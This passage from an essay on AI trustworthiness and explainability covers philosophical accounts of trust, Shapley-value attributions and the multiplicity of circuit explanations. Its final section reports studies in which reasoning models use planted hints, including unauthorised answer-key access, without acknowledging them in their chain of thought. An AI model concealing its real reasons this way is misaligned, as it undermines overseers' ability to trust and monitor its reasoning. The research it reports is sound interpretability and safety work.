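### Recommender systems

J. Adam Carter objected that the theory would count some harmful systems as trustworthy. His main example, as Kelp and Simion report it, is YouTube's recommender system, which the company optimised to keep people watching. The system might do this perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. Simion and Kelp could avoid the problem by counting only functions that involve representing the world accurately, such as identifying tumours. But then they couldn't call AlphaCode, a system for writing computer code, trustworthy or untrustworthy.

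Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They compare it to a gang member who swiftly carries out a killing his boss ordered. The killing is abhorrent, but it counts towards his being a trustworthy gang member. In their view, morality governs how people use the recommender and may give them reason to modify it or stop using it, but has no bearing on how trustworthy it is.

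The gang member is a less helpful example than they suppose, because his boss can rely on him but his victims should not. We therefore need to specify whose trust is in question. A viewer who asks whether the recommender is trustworthy probably wants to know whether it will suggest things worth watching. If she hears that it is excellent at holding her attention, she should take this as a warning. Under the theory, her interests determine which tasks are relevant, but only from among those the system is already obliged to perform.

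Rune Nyrup, one of the two philosophers behind explanatory pragmatism, raised the same objection. He proposes that an AI system's obligations come from the norms that should govern the social practice it is part of. In the loan example, the bank keeps its model because it predicts defaults well overall, and the bank may lose little money if the model does badly for a small minority. Unequal accuracy then breaches no obligation that comes from the model's function, but it could breach the norms of fair lending.

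Kelp and Simion reply that a social practice can have unjust aims. If only practices that benefit everyone count as social practices, recommending videos on YouTube may not be one. They also think it implausible that factory robots have moral obligations merely because they have taken over human jobs. Nyrup could answer that a robot welding car doors has taken over little of moral importance, while a lending model helps decide who gets a loan.

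Kelp and Simion can consistently call the bank's model trustworthy and still tell the bank not to use it. But governments that ask for trustworthy AI want the label to help people decide which systems to accept. On Kelp and Simion's theory, a system could count as trustworthy because it serves the bank well, even if it serves applicants badly.

### Whether only people and institutions can be trustworthy

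The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, rejected the group's central phrase, "trustworthy AI". Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, quote his statement that "only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)".

The usual argument that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy starts from accounts of trust between people. Annette Baier holds that trustworthy people do what we rely on them to do out of goodwill. On other accounts, we must be able to hold them responsible if they let us down. Durán and Pozzi describe how critics such as Ryan and Hatherley apply these accounts to AI, which has no goodwill and can't bear responsibility. Ferrario and colleagues suggest a less demanding account, on which a doctor trusts a system once she relies on it without monitoring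 it. Durán and Pozzi question why ceasing to monitor something should turn reliance into trust.

Critics also fear the effects of talking about trust in AI. Joanna Bryson argues that companies will blame their software to escape liability. DeCamp and Tilburt worry that patients will value doctors less if they confuse a machine's accuracy with the moral trust they place in a person.

Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, bases the denial on what trust is for. Trust helps people overcome their vulnerability, which requires that the trusted party can respond to being trusted. Al thinks that animals and institutions can do this but narrow AI systems can't, and that we should therefore trust those we can hold responsible. This seems right for a system that only reads scans. It is less clear for a language model that changes its behaviour when a user says she is depending on it, though she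 still can't hold the model responsible.

Kelp and Simion reply that trust differs from reliance because it involves what we are entitled to expect. In an example they take from Hawley, a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. We can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he doesn't owe us any. But we are entitled to expect a cancer-detection system to recognise tumours, because that is its function. Kelp and Simion also note that people often say they trust a new, well-maintained car. Durán and Pozzi regard this as a figure of speech, since it would be inappropriate to demand an apology from a car.

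The reply gives a standard that a machine can fail to meet, but not someone to hold responsible for the failure. A patient can say that the system should have recognised her tumour, but only the hospital or the manufacturer can apologise, compensate her or change how the hospital checks its scans.

Some philosophers ask whether an AI system and the people around it are trustworthy together. Replying to Simion and Kelp in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, Song (2023) requires the technology to be reliable and the people involved to be trustworthy. Caltagirone and colleagues likewise attribute trustworthiness to a network of people and artefacts. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock treat an AI system as part of an institution and limit their account to systems that help decide whether someone qualifies for good or bad treatment. They hold that,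 to be trustworthy, such a system must be competent at its task and responsive to the morally important facts, and must publicly provide evidence of both.

Loan decisions clearly fit this account. Suppose two banks use the same model, and it is equally accurate at both. At one bank, staff correct errors in applicants' files, reconsider unusual cases and publish the results of audits. At the other, nobody answers complaints. The system at the first bank could be trustworthy and the system at the second untrustworthy. Trustworthiness here belongs to the system in its use, and we can explain the difference without supposing that the speaker's standards have changed.

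This approach faces two difficulties. Kelp and Simion object to Song that a network can treat a group unjustly even if every person in it has goodwill and every machine is reliable. Purves and colleagues require responsiveness to moral facts, which may answer this objection if the requirement applies to the institution as a whole. They also require public evidence, which is harder to reconcile with the difference between being trustworthy and seeming trustworthy. Kelp and Simion imagine an impeccable person whom a joker has surrounded with false evidence of untrustworthiness. Nobody ought to trust this person, but the person is still trustworthy. A bank that makes excellent decisions in secret might likewise be trustworthy even though nobody ought to trust it.

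Others hold that the machine is not a party to the trust relationship. Sutrop holds that trusting AI really means trusting the people and institutions that develop and use it. Durán and Pozzi object that a system that keeps learning may behave in ways its developers couldn't foresee. Philip Nickel holds that a doctor who gives a system some authority over her decisions is entitled to expect things of it, but that the obligations belong to its developers. The hospital buyer could accept either Sutrop's or Nickel's view and still compare the accuracy of two products, though he would call the better one more reliable rather than more trustworthy.

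### Whether a trustworthy system has to be explainable

Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, discusses two opposing answers. Fan argues that opaque systems are not appropriate objects of trust. Baron argues that we can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if we have a sound inductive basis for it, such as a long record of correct diagnoses. Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

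Everyday trust seems to support Baron. Kearns observes that soldiers trust their leaders without hearing the reasons for an order, and that children trust their teachers without understanding their qualifications. Explanation isn't enough for trust either. A mechanic who truthfully explains that he fixed a car by hitting it with a wrench gives the customer a good reason not to go back. Peters (2024) adds in *Living with Uncertainty* that requiring full transparency from AI before we trust its outputs may be unusually demanding.

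Durán and Pozzi describe computational reliabilism, a way to justify relying on a system without looking inside it. It draws on technical tests, the scientific knowledge and practices that researchers build into the system, and expert debate about its results. For instance, an AI system from BenevolentAI suggested the drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that it could increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the team became more cautious about recommending it for them. This debate did not require anyone to explain how the system had found the drug. But Durán and Pozzi admit that it is unclear how many checks are enough, and a system that passes them may still make a rare and disastrous mistake.

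An accurate system can also base its outputs on unacceptable reasons. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that researchers reported to be about 95% accurate at identifying criminals from photographs of their faces. A judge who sentenced someone because of the curve of their mouth would violate that person's rights, however accurate the network was. To detect this problem, somebody has to find out which features the system uses. In another example, a model classified a man from Vietnam as having a low income despite his large capital gains. An analysis showed that the main factors were his marital status, relationship and education, not his ethnicity or country of origin. This finding is relevant to whether the model was fair, though it doesn't establish that the classification was correct.

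Simion and Kelp think that only some systems have to be explainable. A credit-scoring system probably does, because people need to know why a lender rejected them in order to improve their scores. A diagnostic system need not be particularly explainable to patients. Explanations are meant to produce understanding, and Simion and Kelp think laypeople can understand little of a complicated diagnosis even with an extensive explanation.

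Their theory doesn't clearly support the first half of this. A credit-scoring system has an etiological obligation to be explainable only if explaining its decisions has helped such systems survive. Banks may keep them only because they predict defaults. Where the law requires lenders to give reasons, an unexplainable system might not have lasted, so the obligation could exist in one country but not another.

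A patient can use more than the second half implies. She may never understand how the system reads a scan, but she could understand that it had no access to her earlier scans and ask her doctor to compare them with the new one.

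## Whether a fully stated question has one correct explanation

An engineer and an auditor might agree on who an explanation is for, what it is for and which cases to compare, and still explain the same output differently. If both can be right, a fully stated question can have more than one correct explanation. Such disagreements are easiest to study with feature attributions, because these are numbers whose differences we can calculate.

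### Shapley values

In the loan example, we could replace one applicant's details with another's in any order, because the rule is a simple sum. In most models the order matters. For example, if a model multiplies two inputs, the effect of changing one depends on the current value of the other. Shapley values, which give SHAP its name, solve this by averaging each input's effect over every possible order. They come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

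Let v(S) be the output we expect if we know only the inputs in the set S. In a model with n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the expected output when we learn input i after learning those in S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the formula for the first one reduces to

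φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ].

Merrick and Taly list four conditions that these credits meet. An input that never changes v gets no credit, and two inputs that always change v equally get equal credit. The credits add up to the difference we want to explain. If v is a weighted sum of two simpler functions, the credits are the same weighted sum of the credits for each. Shapley values are the only credits that meet all four conditions, so the question seems to have exactly one answer once v is fixed. To fix v, someone has to decide what output to "expect" when we know only some of the inputs.

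### The copied input

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that outputs its first input and ignores its second, which is always a copy of the first. For example, a bank might record each applicant's income twice, from the application form and from a tax return, and use a model that uses only the figure from the form. Suppose that income is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0, and that we want to explain an output of 1.

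One way to calculate v is to fix the inputs we know and draw the others from the whole population. This breaks the correlation between the inputs, so the form and the tax return may not match. Knowing only the tax return then gives us no information about the output, so v({2}) = 0. Another way is to draw the unknown inputs only from applicants who share the known ones, which keeps the correlation. If the tax return is 1, the form must then also be 1, so v({2}) = 1.

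| | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | Credit for form | Credit for tax return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the correlation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the correlation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Both rows have the same applicant, model and reference population, and each row meets all four of Shapley's conditions for its own v.

Janzing and colleagues think we should always break the correlation. They treat a model's inputs as the causes of its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. If a clerk typed a different number into the tax-return field, the output would stay the same, so the field should get no credit. Woodward's test, which is to consider what would happen if we intervened on an input, gives the same result.

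The usual objection to breaking the correlation is that it requires scoring applicants who could not exist, such as one with an income of 1 on her form and −1 on her tax return. This does no harm here, because the model ignores the tax return. But a model that uses both inputs would not have been trained on such applicants. It might give them strange scores, which would affect the credits assigned to the inputs for real applicants.

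### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether to break or keep the correlation depends on the application, and they support this with two experiments. Breaking the correlation makes the explanation true to the model, while keeping it makes the explanation true to the data.

In the first, they trained a model on Lending Club data to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of credit, then set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the credits that break the correlation. This result was almost inevitable because the model was a weighted sum, apart from a final conversion to a probability. As with the loan rule, each of these credits equals the amount the sum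 changes when we set that feature to its average. Still, an applicant who wants a different decision needs this kind of information.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They trained a type of model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The credits that keep the correlation identified more of the 40 genes, because some credit went to genes the model had left out. But switching to a type of model that spreads its weights over correlated genes had a similar benefit. This suggests that a researcher looking for these genes isn't asking about the first model.

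How the output would change if the model received a different input seems to be a separate question from what an input tells us about the output. In the copied-input example, each question has one answer, and ½ and ½ is the wrong answer to the first. This supports the view that context determines only which question someone is asking.

However, audience, purpose and contrast class don't always tell us which of the two questions is meant. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict death within five years from four features, leaving out body mass index. The method that keeps the correlation still gave body mass index some credit, because it is correlated with features that the model does use. If the missing feature were sex, two auditors could both describe their purpose as checking for discrimination, but the result would be useful to one who wanted to know whether other inputs were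 standing in for sex and misleading to one who wanted to know whether the model used sex directly.

Even when there is only one answer, it may not be much use. If the inputs are independent, both methods give the same credits because there is no correlation to break or keep. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with a mean of 0. Every input gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If the inputs are 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each gets a credit of 5. But adding 1 to the first input would double the output, while adding 1 to the second would increase it by only a tenth.

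### Disagreement and impossibility

Shapley values are only one kind of attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median correlation between two methods' rankings of the features for the same prediction was below 0.5. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem.

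Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means for an input to be absent, what to compare a case with, and which nearby cases to sample. They conclude that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is "usually ill-posed", because the methods rest on different assumptions. *GRANITE* (2026) presents a method for finding regions of the data where different attributions agree. It traces the remaining disagreement to whether a method keeps correlations between inputs and how it treats inputs that affect the output jointly.

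Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more serious limitation in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their result covers methods, such as SHAP, whose credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and which treat inputs separately if the model does. If the model is reasonably flexible and nothing further is assumed about it, nobody can use these credits to predict how it behaves near a given case better than by guessing.

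We can see why from a model with only one input. Suppose that a bank's score depends only on income, the average score is 65, and our applicant scores 50. Her income must get a credit of −15, because the credits have to add up to the difference. This is true whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score, so she can't tell from the credit whether earning a little more would help. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the task and then querying the model directly, for example by entering a slightly higher income. The −15 measures how far her score is below the average, which is not what she asked, so the theorem doesn't show that her question lacks a correct answer.

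In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) examined what happens when several models fit the data equally well. They proved that if inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning free of ties. A computer has checked the proof. In their example, a lender retrains the same kind of model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. Income ranks as the most important feature about half the time, and the debt-to-income ratio does the other half. They found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

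*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares different kinds of model on 20 datasets. Even when two models made the same prediction, at least one of their three most important features differed in 76.8% of cases.

These results are compatible with a single correct explanation of each model, since different models may reach the same output in different ways. They matter more to someone who asks why the bank's data led to her refusal. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the credits over at least 25 models and allowing ties. In the copied-input example, training might produce a model that reads only the form or one that reads only the tax return. The first gives the form a credit of 1 and the tax return 0, and the second gives the reverse, so the average is ½ for each. We got the same numbers by keeping the correlation, but these averages describe the training process instead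 of a single model.

### The XOR experiment

Explanations of a model's internal computation might be less ambiguous than attributions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such explanations are identifiable, meaning that exactly one explanation meets a fixed set of validity standards. They fixed the goal (explaining the behaviour of one trained network) and the way of simplifying that network. Two explanations counted as incompatible if they described different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

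Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, so it is small enough that they could search all its circuits, using two common strategies.

The first strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each of these 85 as a series of logic gates, such as AND and OR. On average, a circuit had 535.8 readings consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543.

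The second strategy is to start with an algorithm, such as "check that at least one input is 1, and that they are not both 1", and look for units that hold its intermediate results. Researchers test a match by giving those units the values they have for a different input and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the XOR network and found that both matched perfectly, with 159 ways to map them onto its units.

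Examples from another XOR network in their appendix help explain the large numbers. One unit has its highest value when both inputs are 0, a lower value when only one is 1, and its lowest value when both are 1. If we count only the highest value as "on", the unit computes "neither input is 1". If we also count the middle values as "on", it computes "the inputs are not both 1". Either reading can be part of a consistent account of the circuit.

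Someone who believes in a single correct explanation could say that both readings are too crude because the unit registers how many of the inputs are 1. On this view, the ambiguity arises because Méloux and colleagues allowed only logic gates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure of explanatory faithfulness, which compares an explanation's intermediate values with the real activations, would score the counting description higher than either gate. But we couldn't use it to choose which of the perfect circuits to describe.

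The standards do rule out many explanations. In the same network from the appendix, only four of 56 candidate formulas for XOR had a perfect match, so an auditor who proposed one of the other 52 would be wrong, whatever her purpose.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The figures for the first strategy are underestimates, because they skipped the densest circuits to save time. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% did under the second.

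The number fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. This effect was significant only up to four gates.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can combine with each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits.

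### Stricter causal tests

Méloux and colleagues suggest several responses, one of which is to demand more from an explanation. The tests above check the parts of the network that an explanation mentions, but not always the parts it leaves out. Under a stricter standard called causal abstraction, an explanation has to account for all of the network's states, and researchers have to justify leaving any part out.

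This doesn't involve anyone's purpose, and it might eliminate many of the 85 circuits, since a circuit that computes XOR on its own may not be what produces the answer when the whole network is running. However, the more of the network an explanation has to cover, the closer it comes to a full record of the computation, which is unique but of little use. To shorten it, we have to decide which details don't matter, and that usually depends on what we want to do with the explanation.

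The circuits could also all be real. If a bridge has two cables and either could hold it up alone, an explanation that includes only one is incomplete but not false. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that circuits in a language model don't work quite like this. They studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They found one circuit for this task, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections.

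The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, but each gets every answer right with the rest of the model switched off. With either circuit removed, the rest of GPT-2 chose the right name only about 46% of the time, no better than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections were still there. So listing the two circuits as independent mechanisms doesn't give a complete explanation.

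### Preferring the shortest explanation

Another response is to choose the simplest explanation that passes the tests. Méloux and colleagues doubt this is enough, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question dismissing a completely different explanation just because it has one more unit. Chen, Jin and colleagues found a circuit for the same GPT-2 task with only three connections, but none of the three was essential, because they could still find other good circuits when they ruled out any one of them.

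Simplicity also depends on how we measure it. Gauderis and colleagues' measure takes into account how difficult it is to relate a model's parts to human concepts. By this measure, simplicity again depends on the audience, and often on the purpose too, since what someone wants to do usually determines which concepts she needs.

### Grouping equivalent explanations

Many of the explanations may only look different. If two programs sort a list in the same way but store it in different places, we might say that they use the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. They estimate this by making many variants of each model, which should share that model's interpretation, and checking whether the variants' internal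 representations are as similar to the other model's as they are to those of the model they were made from.

The study tested this on models that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. It used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 models for each. Models with the same algorithm scored high for equivalence. Models with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, but only 0.01 when compared with models that used counting.

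Whether the four sorting algorithms count as one explanation or four depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to know whether a model sorts or counts can treat them as one, but an engineer who wants to change the sorting step can't. Sun and Toneva say that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, and that definitions of equivalence without one have pathological results. The choice of level depends in turn on our purpose. Their method also makes the variants by altering parts outside a model's circuit, so in practice we need to choose a circuit first.

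Studies of language models disagree about whether different circuits are equivalent. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five models for copying a word from earlier in a sequence. Repeated searches produced different circuits even when they used the same kind of text, but the circuits seemed to carry out the same computation. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections that most circuits shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

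In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) instead varied the search settings, using only options from published work. The study used a small version of GPT-2 and the same sentence-completion task as Chen, Jin and colleagues. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections, and the circuits' behaviour was almost uncorrelated. Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Pairs of these statements differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

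The results may be compatible, since Makou and colleagues repeated one procedure and Mahale compared many. Circuits from the same procedure might be interchangeable even if those from different procedures are not. But an auditor can't assume that two circuits are equivalent just because both passed a test. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to treat the choice between units, circuits and larger patterns as a hypothesis, and to look for a level at which the explanation stays the same. They add that the right level depends partly on what we want to explain.

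A question that seems specific, such as how a model does a task, may also combine several questions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for different examples of one task. Such differences can't explain the XOR results, though, because each of the 85 circuits gives the right answer for every possible pair of inputs.

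### Accepting several explanations

We could also accept that there is no single correct explanation. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, make identical predictions from different starting points. Méloux and colleagues point out that, on a pragmatic view, several explanations can be acceptable if they help us predict or control a system.

This response makes purpose central. Stating the purpose shows when we can ignore other explanations, but it doesn't necessarily pick out one as correct. If we only want to predict the XOR network's output, all 85 circuits are equally good, so we can use any one of them. If we want to stop the network from computing XOR, we need to know about the alternatives, because removing one circuit may leave another working.

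### Whether toy networks are a good guide

The networks that Méloux and colleagues searched completely are tiny, and large language models may be different. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks has to show why. In their results, larger networks had more explanations, but networks with more to learn had fewer. A large language model is larger and also has more to learn, so we can't predict from these trends alone whether it would have more explanations or fewer.

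The findings from GPT-2 show that the problem isn't confined to toy networks, although GPT-2 is also small by current standards. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied somewhat larger models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. One of the test questions asks for the villain of *The Lion King*, Scar, by way of its hero, Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 units and replaced their values with the ones they took when the model was given a simpler question, such as who the film's main character is. This usually changed the model's preferred answer to that of the simpler question, for example from Scar to Simba.

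Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no units in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line between these groups after seeing some of the results, so the difference needs further testing. If it is confirmed, a question about one confident answer may have fewer competing explanations than the XOR experiment suggests, at least among the units that researchers select.

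## Whether an explanation found on some inputs holds on others

The XOR network can receive only four different inputs, so Méloux and colleagues could test every explanation on all of them. Nobody can do this with a language model, so researchers collect some examples of a behaviour, find the parts of the model that matter for those examples, and describe what the parts do. This explains the behaviour only on inputs like those, and anyone who states the explanation without that limit is making a prediction about untested inputs.

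The prediction can easily fail. Suppose the bank's neural network has a unit that seems to hold each applicant's years in the job. All the applicants so far come from a town where people start work at 20 and never change employer, so a unit that held their age minus 20 would have the same values. The bank then starts lending in a city, where a woman of 45 has been in her job for 2 years, and the unit's value for her is 25. The label "years in the job" was already wrong when the bank lent only in the town, even though it matched the unit's value for every applicant there.

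### One neuron, several meanings

Similarly, a neuron in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, responded to different things in different collections of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, searched 624,712 sentences from four collections for those that activated particular neurons most strongly. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that began with a date and described an event. In novels, its top sentences described someone taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

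Other neurons, like neuron 221, also showed different patterns in different collections. The researchers labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets had come from a neuron and which were random. Both labellers found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the random ones. However, each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion" and trace it partly to the way BERT arranges sentences internally. Sentences from each collection occupy their own region, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction within a region will therefore probably be similar, whatever the direction represents. The researchers found patterns about as often in random directions as in neurons.

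Some meanings carried over from one collection to another. The researchers also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed this pattern. Only 1.9% showed it in all four collections, but chance alone would have produced almost none.

Researchers still often judge a description of a neuron by its top examples. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show why this is a poor test even within one dataset. Imagine a neuron that responds to pets, and six test images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The three images that activate the neuron all show pets, but they also all show animals, so "animal" does as well as "pet". A better score is

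(images where the neuron is active and the description fits) / (images where at least one of these is true).

"Pet" then scores 3/3 = 1 and "animal" scores 3/6 = 0.5. Only five of the 18 measures, including this one, passed two basic checks of whether a score falls when a description becomes too narrow or too broad.

Even this measure depends on which images we use. Without the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" would also score 3/3. If we added a wolf and it activated the neuron, "pet" would fall to 3/4. In Oikarinen and colleagues' framework, a score always applies to a specific combination of description, network and dataset.

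### Circuits on new examples

A circuit can also depend on the examples researchers choose to define the task, even though they test it by intervening on the model instead of just looking for patterns. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* varies the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks in three language models. For each of 136 pairs of variants, researchers found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other. Both circuits carried over in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

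In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a particular box. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the whole model's preference for the right answer, and 0 if it does no better than having no circuit. In the model Qwen2.5, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, circuits for continuing a repeated sequence carried over in both directions in all nine comparisons.

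A circuit can also succeed on every example because it contains more than one mechanism. The same researchers looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1 using a mix of sums and questions about boxes. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as well as circuits found separately for each task. The circuit found on sums alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on sums. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit were also in one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who had tested only the mixed circuit might have thought the model did both tasks in the same way.

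Circuits found on different inputs can also contain different connections but work the same way. Makou and colleagues found their 75 word-copying circuits by searching separately on rarer and more common words. Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one range of frequencies, as if the model had a separate mechanism for those words. But adding these connections to a shared core improved copying in the other ranges 81–97% as much as in their own. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues also trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised rule after another, and the tests detected the two mechanisms.

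Even so, the copying circuits didn't carry over equally well in both directions. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to circuit size, because the search kept more connections for the rarer words. A circuit can therefore fail on new inputs because the search left out some connections, even if the model processes those inputs in the same way.

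Arithmetic provides better evidence of a real limit. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models sums in digits, such as 44 + 22, and the same sums in words. The median model answered 87.4% correctly in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. For each model, the researchers identified the circuit of units that mattered most for sums in digits and measured how much the sums in words relied on it. Models almost always got the answer wrong when they barely used this circuit, and made fewer mistakes when they used it more. The circuit mostly fails to apply where the model also fails to add correctly, so its failure on Italian is useful information about the model.

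An explanation that holds on new inputs may still be too general to be of much use. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of each of six tasks. With one search method and circuits built from large components, a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. But removing another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of only 0.7 percentage points. The recurring components seem to matter for nearly everything the model does. Circuits built from individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but only 3.9% of an example's circuit recurred that often.

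### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) compares how well probes and the features found by sparse autoencoders detect whether a question is answerable. On data like the training data, the probes were about 90% accurate and the best features about 80%. Results on new datasets varied greatly. Several features and the probe did well on questions about equations, but few of the top features did well elsewhere.

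Such failures may occur because a classifier has picked up an accidental feature of its training data, like the unit that held age instead of years in the job. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tests this idea on three tasks. Removing the features that looked accidental helped a little, but most of the drop in performance on new data remained. Many of the other features were apparently relevant to the task but unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

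*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found in controlled experiments that sparse autoencoders failed on new combinations of known features, and performed close to chance in the hardest settings. By contrast, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that classifiers did better on unfamiliar kinds of images when they used sparse-autoencoder features instead of a vision model's original representations.

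### What language models admit

A language model can write a new chain of thought for every question, so its explanations don't have to carry over from old inputs. But a model that is honest about its reasons on some questions may not be on others. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. If a model changes its answer to the one in the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention this. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

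Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. He measured admissions in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an admission, and a panel of three language models judged the remaining cases.

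| Hint | Changes to the hinted answer | Admitted, according to Claude | Admitted, according to search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

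Young concludes that models are less open about social pressure, such as a professor's opinion, than about breaking rules. Claude's judgements support this, but by the other method the models acknowledge the professor's opinion more often than any other influence. Presumably they often mentioned it without treating it as their reason. Young also says that rankings are stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B is seventh of the 12 models by one and first by the other. Comparisons can therefore reverse depending on whether a model only has to mention an influence or has to treat it as a reason.

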